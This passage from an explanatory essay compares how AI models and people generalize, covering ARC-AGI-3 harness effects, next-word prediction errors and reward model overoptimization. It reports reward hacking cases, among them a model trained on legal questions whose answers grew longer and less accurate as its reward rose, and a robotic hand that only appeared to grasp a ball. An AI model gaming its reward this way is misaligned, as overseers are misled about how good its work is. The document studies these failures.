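The choice of harness mattered more than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that Astra scored 34 points higher with no reasoning in the Provider Adapter than at maximum effort in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run also cost less, about $19,000 against $26,000 for the best Standard run. OpenAI had noticed the effect with an earlier model. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game where no leading model had passed the first level with the official harness. GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with retained reasoning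 and compression.

### Did the model or the harness generalize?

Astra's parameters were the same in both harnesses, and neither harness supplied the rules or goal of any game, so whatever Astra worked out about a game must have come from its training and its own exploration. The Provider Adapter added memory, while in the Standard harness Astra lost anything it had worked out but not written down by the next request. The 37-point gap between the best scores is therefore mostly evidence about how well the model keeps track of what it has learned. If a harness gave hints about the games, its programmers would have done part of the generalizing, but a general memory system gives no such hints.

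It is debatable which harness allows a fairer comparison with people. The human testers had no notepad, but they remembered their reasoning between moves, which favours the Provider Adapter. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models because it is the same for every developer. It also thinks a future artificial general intelligence, which it defines as a system that can acquire any human skill as efficiently as a human can, should be able to solve the games with that harness.

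A score is hard to interpret unless we know which harness was used. TNW reports that many outlets, including TNW itself, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although only Sol's score came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness, which is still eight times as high. ARC Prize now distinguishes the two harnesses on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*. Harnesses may explain much of the difference between other models too. Strands Agents, which develops an open-source harness, says that Opus 5 scored 99.95% with it. This is a vendor's own claim, and it would be stronger evidence if ARC Prize confirmed it on its unpublished games.

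ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness called PRO-LONG, which let the model write and run code. For a maze game with guards, Astra wrote a program to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols, and one to check its predictions against what happened. ARC Prize treats the results as the combined performance of Astra and its tools.

The comparison with people uses the Provider Adapter harness. At maximum effort, Astra needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that once a leading model has worked out how a game operates, it usually plays about as efficiently as people. ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even on games they could solve. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize describes the result as "effectively reaching human parity on the benchmark", but the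 quotation doesn't mention the harness.

An action count covers only the experience a player gets inside the game. People also bring a lifetime of other experience, and Astra brings whatever was in its training data. If that data included thousands of small puzzle games, a new ARC game could be just another example of a familiar kind of task for Astra, as a new invented language was for Lake and Baroni's network. The result is good evidence that Astra, with its memory system, can learn an unfamiliar game of this kind in fewer actions than a typical successful player. It doesn't show that Astra would gain more skill than people from the same prior knowledge and experience. The games also have fixed goals and no element of chance, and ARC Prize says it isn't claiming that Astra is a general intelligence.

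### Sutskever's claim that models generalize "dramatically worse than people"

Ilya Sutskever, co-founder of Safe Superintelligence and former chief scientist at OpenAI, said in a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, that current models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He called this obvious and fundamental. One of his examples is a coding model that introduces a second bug while fixing the first, then brings back the first while fixing the second.

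Sutskever compares models to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours, memorises every technique and becomes one of the best. Another student practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Sutskever and Patel both expect the second student to have the better career. Sutskever thinks models are an extreme case of the first student, because developers collect every competition problem they can find and generate more. He also suspects that developers choose training tasks that resemble the tests they want to do well on, which would help explain why models score better on tests than their economic effects would suggest.

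Patel asks why models need so much more data than people and, separately, why it is so much harder to teach them what one wants. A new researcher can pick up a way of thinking by talking with a mentor and reading the mentor's code, without a score for every attempt. Sutskever's example is a teenager who learns to drive in about ten hours. The teenager can tell how well the driving is going long before any final result. Sutskever attributes this ability to an internal value function, a running estimate of how good the current situation is.

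The teenager doesn't start from nothing, because vision and movement have evolved over hundreds of millions of years. Sutskever accepts that this helps with driving. He recalls that at five he could already recognise cars well enough to drive, although he had spent most of his life in his parents' house. But he argues that evolution can't explain why people are good at learning mathematics and programming, which hardly existed until recently. If people learn those quickly and reliably too, they probably have a better general method of learning.

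This answer is reasonable but not conclusive, because people may use much older abilities to learn a recent skill like programming. Lake and colleagues list number, space, objects and other people's goals among the things children understand very early. A programmer who imagines data moving through a program may be using knowledge of how objects move. Sutskever also relies mostly on examples and gives no number for "dramatically".

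According to The Decoder's *Ilya Sutskever says a new learning paradigm is necessary* (2025), Sutskever said that scaling up current methods would keep bringing improvements, but that "something important" would still be missing. He posted this clarification on X a few days after the interview, which some readers had taken to mean that larger models would stop improving. Higher scores alone therefore can't show that he is wrong. Astra's result is relevant to his claim because it also includes a count of actions, though only those taken within each game.

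### The case that brains learn by dense sampling too

In *Direct-fit to nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) argue that the brain works much like an artificial neural network. They say both adjust an enormous number of connections to fit an enormous number of examples, without needing to find the rule that produced those examples. They call this direct fit and compare it to evolution, which adapts animals to their surroundings without any understanding.

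Hasson and colleagues accept that such a system fails outside the range of its data. They trained a network on a sine wave between −5 and 5, and like the networks fitted to x², it was accurate inside that range and wrong outside. They then changed the target so that it followed the sine wave only between −5 and 5 and varied irregularly beyond it. Someone who had discovered the sine rule would now be wrong outside the original range. When they retrained the network on data from −15 to 15, it fitted the whole curve. They think that the world is usually more like the irregular curve, and that the best way to handle it is to sample so widely that few situations fall outside the range.

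The main example is face recognition. A network called FaceNet trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people and could then very accurately tell apart people who were not in those pictures. People know only about 5,000 faces and are often worse at recognising faces from ethnic groups they have rarely met. A network trained only on Western faces would show the same weakness. We would expect this if people, too, do well mainly within the range of their experience.

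The argument also depends on how much data people get. Hasson and colleagues point out that a person may see thousands of examples of an everyday category in a year, each from thousands of angles, and that a child hears several million words a year. For vision, these numbers make the gap between people and networks look much smaller, but they are less convincing for language. At 5 million words a year, a child hears 75 million by the age of 15. GPT-2, the language model they discuss, was trained on 40 gigabytes of text, which at six bytes a word is nearly 7 billion words, about 90 times as many. Yet its output showed far less knowledge of the world than a 15-year-old has. But a child also learns by seeing what people are talking about, and by acting and getting responses.

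Hasson and colleagues accept that, besides direct fit, people can look for general rules and use them in situations quite unlike any they have met. They say that the networks of 2020 failed badly at carrying knowledge across contexts. They suggest that people's deliberate reasoning grows out of direct fit, but they leave open how.

### Measurements that could separate these views

A network given the same data as people should catch up with them if they learn better mainly because their data are richer, and stay behind if they have a better method. Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024) ran a test of this kind in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*. They used results from 35 chicks that had hatched in darkness and spent their first week with a single virtual object, which turned back and forth through 60 degrees on a screen. In the second week,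 the chicks could recognise the object from eleven new ranges of viewpoint.

Pandey and colleagues rebuilt the chamber in a video game engine, recorded 10,000 images from a chick's point of view for each version of the experiment, and trained networks on those images alone. Like the chicks, the networks learned to recognise objects from new angles. Those that used the timing of the images as a teaching signal tended to succeed and fail on the same viewpoints as the chicks. So a network can learn this skill without millions of photographs. A week with one object also provides a lot of visual experience, because the object completed a turn every six seconds, or about 100,000 turns in the week.

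This supports Hasson and colleagues on vision. However, Pandey and colleagues scored each network by training a simple classifier on top of it with labelled images from the test viewpoints, and the chicks never got such labels. The experiment also did not test mathematics or programming, where Sutskever thinks the human advantage is clearest.

To test his claim, researchers could invent a subject that has no close counterpart in school or on the internet, such as a small formal language with unusual rules. They would give people and models the same explanations and exercises, and compare their learning curves from the first exercise. Hiding familiar cues from the people, as Dubey and colleagues did, would show how much of any human advantage comes from prior knowledge. The test items should range from near copies of the exercises to problems that need a new combination of rules. If people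 learn purely by direct fit, their accuracy should also fall sharply as the problems become less like the exercises.

The story of the two students suggests another experiment, in which a developer would train copies of one model on different amounts of competitive programming and then test them on other work, such as maintaining a large program. Sutskever's account predicts that, after a certain point, more practice would raise the competition score but barely improve performance on the other work.

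The hardest thing to measure about a model like Astra is what it knew before the test. The experimenters who tested the chess network on new kinds of board could exclude those boards from its training data. Similarly, a developer who controls the training data, and only such a developer, could train a large model without any games of a certain type and then count how many actions it needs to learn one.

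## Checking claims about language models

Developers usually train a language model in several stages, and the right answers come from a different source in each. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text people have written. In preference training, it learns to write responses people would choose over others. Developers also train many models on problems with checkable answers, such as those in mathematics and programming. Someone who says a language model generalizes well could be referring to any of these tasks.

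| Stage | What counts as right | Who or what supplies it | A typical measurement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | The word that came next | The people who wrote the text | Loss on text held back from training |
| Preference training | The response people prefer | A second network that imitates people's choices | How often people prefer the model's responses |
| Checkable tasks | A correct answer or a working program | An answer key or a set of tests | Share of new problems solved |

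A good result in one row is weak evidence of good results in the others. A model that predicts web pages very accurately may still give advice that people dislike.

### Predicting what people write

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. In pretraining, the model receives the start of a passage and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next in the passage. The model is therefore trained to predict what people write, including their mistakes.

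Suppose that 70% of the training passages that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". A model that gives these words probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. A model that gives them 0.99 and 0.01 has an average loss of 1.39, even though it gives the correct answer a higher probability. The rest of a passage can help, because a model can learn that encyclopedias name Canberra, but training still rewards it for predicting what the writer says, even when the writer is wrong.

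Matching what people write is also a different task from the one the writers did. Someone who writes out a sum has to do the arithmetic, while the model only has to make the right digits probable, using whatever method it learned in training.

*Embers of Autoregression* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2023) argues that training a model to predict the next word affects which mistakes it makes. The paper compares this to biology, where the way an animal lives helps explain its abilities. Clark's nutcrackers bury thousands of seeds a year and dig them up months later, and they do better on tests of spatial memory than scrub jays, which rely much less on buried seeds. The paper recommends treating a model that solves mathematics problems as a next-word predictor being used for mathematics.

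Their main prediction is that a model will do better when the right answer is a likely piece of text, even if the task has nothing to do with likelihood. By Bayes' rule,

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) · P(output)

In a shift cipher, every letter moves a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so a coded message has exactly one right decoding. The last factor, how common the decoded sentence is in ordinary text, therefore shouldn't matter. But a model's estimates are never exact, so near misses keep some probability. Suppose the middle factor is 0.9 for the right decoding and 0.01 for a near miss, but the near miss is 1,000 times as common in ordinary text. Multiplying the two factors gives the near miss a relative weight of 10 against 0.9, so the model will probably write the near miss.

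To test this, McCoy and colleagues took 100 sentences from a news site. They made less likely versions by swapping in improbable words of the same length, and very unlikely ones by shuffling those words. They also compared common tasks with rare ones that are equally complex. These are some of the accuracies of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model:

| Task | Easier case | Accuracy | Harder case | Accuracy |
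|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decode a shift of 13 | Likely sentence as the answer | 51% | Unlikely answer | 13% |
| Reverse a list of words | Likely sentence as the answer | 97% | Unlikely answer | 53% |
| Translate into Pig Latin | Most common version | 42% | Rare version | 23% |
| Encode with a shift of 13 | Likely sentence as the input | 21% | Unlikely input | 11% |

The mistakes were often fluent. GPT-4 correctly decoded "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning" from a shift of 13, which people often use online to hide spoilers. With a shift of 12, which is over 100 times rarer, it produced "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 spelled 99.9% of 1,000 test words correctly, so spelling wasn't the obstacle.

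Someone who can shift letters back by 13 can also shift them back by 12, because the rule is the same. So a high score on one cipher would be good evidence that a person had learned the rule, but it wasn't good evidence that GPT-4 had. McCoy and colleagues claim only that some cases are harder than others for these models. They used simple prompts, and point out that asking a model to work step by step can raise its accuracy a lot.

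OpenAI's o1 model, released in preview in 2024, does work step by step, because it was trained on reasoning problems. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*, gave it some of the same tests. It did much better than earlier models on rare tasks, forming acronyms from the second letters of words with 99.9% accuracy, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely. The gap between common and rare tasks also reappeared on harder problems, such as sorting words that all begin with "i".

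OpenAI has since replaced both models, so these percentages don't describe current ones. A system that can write and run code, one of the remedies McCoy and colleagues suggest, could also decode any shift cipher exactly. Their method is still useful because a tester can keep the rule fixed, vary how common the answer is, and see whether accuracy changes.

### Reward models

Developers can't ask people to judge every response during training. Instead, they show people pairs of responses, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model to predict the choices. The reward model gives each response a score r, and the usual formula turns the scores into a prediction:

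P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

If A scores one point higher than B, the formula predicts that people will choose A about 73% of the time.

Developers commonly use the scores in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n responses and a program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the language model's parameters so that it produces high-scoring responses more often. Both methods search for high scores, so maximising a reward model's scores can be unsafe even if the model is accurate on average.

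Suppose a reward model ranks 999 of every 1,000 responses correctly but gives its highest scores to the remaining one, which is nonsense. It would rank at least 99.8% of random pairs correctly. A program that keeps the highest-scoring of ten responses would keep nonsense about 1% of the time. Searching more responses with the same reward model would raise that to about 10% for 100 responses, 63% for 1,000, and nearly 100% for 10,000.

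The adversary that beat KataGo found rare errors by searching for them. Optimising a language model against a reward model can also find such errors, even when nobody intends an attack. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the problem as a shift in distribution. Developers fit the reward model to one distribution of responses, and optimisation then produces another, concentrated where the reward model scores responses much too highly.

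A reward model's errors matter most among the highest-scoring responses. *Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyses an idealised form of reinforcement learning that multiplies each response's original probability by exp(r/β), where r is the response's score and a smaller β means stronger optimisation. If scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1 and β is 0.1, the top tenth of responses ends up with 63% of the probability and the bottom half with less than 1%. The reward model could rank the bottom half at random with almost no effect. But if it ranked the best 40% in reverse order, increasing the optimisation would concentrate probability on responses at the 60th percentile of true quality.

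### Gao's experiment with a "gold" model

Measuring reward model overoptimization directly would require people to judge an enormous number of responses. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) instead used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the gold model, in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used most of these to train smaller "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

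They measured the amount of optimisation by the KL divergence, the average of log(new probability / old probability) over the responses that the optimised model gives. It is zero if nothing has changed. For best-of-n sampling it depends only on n:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

With d for the square root of the KL divergence, the gold score followed

R(d) = d(a − b·d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. The score is zero for the original model, and one unit is one standard deviation of the gold scores. The formula gives a parabola that peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to zero at d = a/b. With invented values of a = 1 and b = 0.2, the results are:

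| d | KL | Responses to choose from, n | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | about 6 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 4 | about 150 | 1.20 |
| 2.5 | 6.25 | about 1,400 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 16 | about 24 million | 0.80 |
| 5 | 25 | about 200 billion | 0 |

Most of the gain comes from the first few choices. Beyond about 1,400 responses, each increase in n raises the proxy score and lowers the gold score. At d = 5, the selected responses are no better than the original model's, but a developer who looked only at the proxy score would see steady improvement.

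Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to n = 1,000 and then tested it up to n = 60,000, where it still fitted. This was a real prediction, because they chose the formula before seeing the later results. Reinforcement learning followed a different curve, R(d) = d(a − b·log d), and needed a much larger KL divergence for the same effect. We therefore can't use KL divergence to compare how much different methods optimise.

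Larger proxies and more training data both improved the gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than guessing. Developers often add a KL penalty to keep the model close to the original. This penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues caution that this finding may depend on their training settings.

They suggest two reasons why the gold score falls behind the proxy score. One is noise. If a proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, then

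expected gold gain = proxy gain × Var(gold) / (Var(gold) + Var(noise))

If the noise in the proxy has the same variance as the gold score, a response that scores two points above average on the proxy will, on average, score one point above average on the gold model. Such noise wastes part of the optimisation but never makes the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to extrapolation. If longer answers are better throughout the training data, the proxy may learn to score longer answers higher at any length, and optimisation then produces answers far longer than any in the data. The network that fitted x² between −1 and 1 failed at x = 3 for the same reason.

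The gold model makes the experiment possible, but the experiment can measure only how far a proxy departs from its labeller, not how far the labeller departs from what people want. Gao and colleagues mention a robotic hand, trained on human feedback, that learned to look as if it was grasping a ball without grasping it. People had approved of what they saw, so a perfect model of their approval would have rewarded the same behaviour.

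### Reward models since 2022

Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on people's comparisons. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that these methods over-optimise too. Gao's formula for reinforcement learning fitted the results well, with GPT-4's judgements in place of the gold score.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the gold-model experiment with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and asked how much optimisation a given amount of preference data can support. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the best achievable gain grows roughly in proportion to

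√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the limit on KL. Once K exceeds log M, optimising further brings no more real improvement, and the only remedy is more data. But the logarithm makes data a slow remedy. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 multiplies √(log M) by only about 1.4.

The experiments clearly show that the peak gold score grows slowly with M, but they are less clear about whether it grows as √(log M) or log M. For the smallest proxy with noiseless labels, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score and log M explained 99.0%. Aouad and colleagues also used the gold score to decide when to stop optimising. A developer who has only the proxy can't do that, and would usually stop too early or too late.

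Developers often choose reward models by their accuracy on benchmarks. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested over 100 of them on 1,865 prompts, mostly by having them pick the one right response out of four. The best scored 84.1%. The scores were a good guide to a reward model's performance in best-of-n sampling, but a weaker guide for reinforcement learning, where results could be much worse if the reward model and the language model came from different model families. The top scorer therefore wasn't always the best choice for reinforcement learning.

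A reward model that scores better in validation can be worse for training a language model. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes reward models that write out their reasoning before giving a score. On validation tasks, they consistently beat reward models that give only a score, but this advantage shrinks and often reverses when developers train a language model to maximise the scores they give.

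The exploited errors can be simple. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a case in which a reward model had accidentally learned to give high scores to responses containing apologies. The language model then apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a more worrying case, because the model's answers looked better while becoming less accurate. After reinforcement learning on legal questions, its accuracy on 320 held-out examples fell by 43 percentage points. It got 141 examples wrong that it had previously got right, and only 4 right that it had previously got wrong. Its answers grew by 86 words on average and contained more citations and legal jargon. Early in training, between steps 15 and 45 of a 476-step run, the reward rose from −0.350 to −0.088 while accuracy on a smaller test set fell from 50% to 33%, so anyone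 who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

When responses are very short, testers can find the ones a reward model scores highest without sampling. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) describes a method that scores and ranks every possible one-token response to a prompt. This finds the exact maximum, but it quickly becomes impractical for longer responses, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10 billion two-token responses.

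### Do good faces mean good values?

Some people who write about AI safety used to expect that human values would be too complicated for a machine to learn without leaving out something vital. Others have since argued, by analogy with image generators, that networks should be able to learn human values well. Human faces are complicated too, yet networks learned to draw them without leaving out noses or any other important feature.

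Critics reply that the two networks would do different jobs. A face generator draws typical faces, not the image that a face detector would score highest. Searching for that image tends to produce something that doesn't look human. But if a network scored plans by human values, people would want to use it to find the plan with the highest score. It would have to stay accurate under a hard search, which is much more difficult than being accurate on typical examples.

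Defenders of the analogy answer that a planner could look for plans that are both realistic and good, rather than only maximising the score. Some image generators do something similar by combining a model of realistic images with a classifier that steers them towards a chosen subject. The critics agree that this helps, but say it does so by giving up quality for typicality. Little quality is lost with faces, because the training images include many. One critic predicted that if a generator were trained on every kind of image except faces and then steered by a face classifier, it would produce strange, nightmarish faces. A plan for something nobody has done before would have the same problem.

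The critics are right that drawing faces well isn't evidence that a learned score stays reliable under heavy optimisation. In Gao's curves, the same proxy improved responses under light optimisation and damaged them under heavy optimisation. The curves also support part of the defence, since staying close to the original model did produce real gains. Whether those gains are enough depends on how far the results people want are from the data.

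This disagreement is often confused with two others. Some critics say that an advanced system would certainly know what people value but might not act on it, and a test of knowledge can't settle whether it would. Others worry that the people who supply the labels could be fooled. If a task is hard enough, making a result look good may be easier than achieving it, and even a perfect model of the labellers' judgements would then reward results that only look good.

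### A wrong target learned correctly

A system can do harm even when its learned function matches the target exactly. In *A Surprising Development in the Study of Multi-layer Parameterized Graphical Function Approximators*, Davis describes a system that favours theft because it correctly predicts that theft will add money to a bank account.

More data or a better network wouldn't help, because the predictions are already right. A test set wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the predicted balances would match the actual ones. The developers could leave out examples of theft if they could recognise them, but this system has access only to the balance. By contrast, Gao's proxies failed because they differed from the gold model, and more comparisons made them fail less.

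Davis suggests that it would be safer to use networks to imitate processes people already trust, and to limit search to what the learned values can support. He accepts that this may not be enough if such systems have to compete with others that search harder.

### Does training on checkable tasks carry over?

In mathematics and programming, developers can avoid reward models by having a program compare the final answer with a key or run tests on the code. The reward is then exact, but it covers only what the program checks, so a model can be rewarded for reaching the right number by faulty reasoning or for writing code that passes the tests but fails on other inputs. The larger question is whether this training also makes a model better at other tasks.

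Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, compared more than 20 open models with extra training in reasoning. Most of those that did well in mathematics failed to carry their gains over to other kinds of task. To find out why, they trained copies of one model on mathematics alone. Copies trained by reinforcement learning generalized well to other fields, while copies trained on worked solutions often lost general abilities. Since all the copies started from the same model, the training method must account for much of the difference.

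How well reinforcement learning transfers also depends on the field. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) used 92,000 checkable examples from six fields. Models improved easily in mathematics, code and science even when they trained on other fields, but to improve in logic puzzles, simulation and reasoning about tables, they needed training in the field itself. Cheng and colleagues connect this to pretraining data, which contains far more mathematics, code and science. If they are right, some apparent transfer is reinforcement learning drawing out abilities the model already had.

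Both studies relied mainly on tests that a program can mark, so they provide little evidence about work that people have to judge. For such work, developers sometimes have another language model check responses against a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for a good response. Zhang and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write rubrics for medical questions and refine them by comparing pairs of very good responses. A model trained with the refined rubrics won 34.4% of comparisons with a stronger model, against 21.7% for one trained with the initial rubrics. GPT-4.1 also judged those comparisons, so the increase could partly reflect its biases. But scores on a medical benchmark with expert-written criteria also rose, from 0.300 to 0.351.

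### Solved problems and rejected papers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), the best score was about 5% when the test came out in July 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% in September 2026. The problems weren't quite the same, because Epoch AI, the research organisation that runs the test, published a corrected version in June 2026. According to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the new version had 43 Tier 4 problems instead of 50, and the update fixed errors in 42% of the problems across all tiers.

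These corrections explain little of the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 problems had been impossible to get right, a model scoring 5% would have solved only about 9% of the rest.

Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) got a very different result in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished machine learning papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' own authors rejected both results. They repeated one project with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and got a similar outcome, so the failure probably wasn't specific to one model.

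The two results could mean that language models succeed where a program can mark the answer and fail where people have to judge, but they also fit several other explanations. A Tier 4 problem ends in a single answer, while a research project requires a long series of decisions. If a model made each decision correctly 99% of the time and any mistake spoiled the result, it would succeed on about 90% of tasks with ten decisions but only about 5% of tasks with 300, whether a program or a person marked them. The two results also involved different models and different subjects. Finally, researchers have to decide what would count as an interesting result, whereas a mathematics problem states exactly what to find.

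Two papers are also a very small sample. Even if the authors would accept half of all such papers, they would reject both of these a quarter of the time. At 95% confidence, the acceptance rate could be as high as 78%.

Researchers could separate these explanations by giving one model four kinds of task in the same field. In mathematics, one short task could use problems with an answer key, and the other could use pairs of proofs that experts compare for clarity. One long task could be a proof of hundreds of steps that a program checks line by line, and the other could be an original paper that experts review. If the model did badly on both long tasks and well on both short ones, length would be the more likely cause. If it did badly on both tasks that experts judge and well on the other two, the more likely cause would be the source of the right answers.
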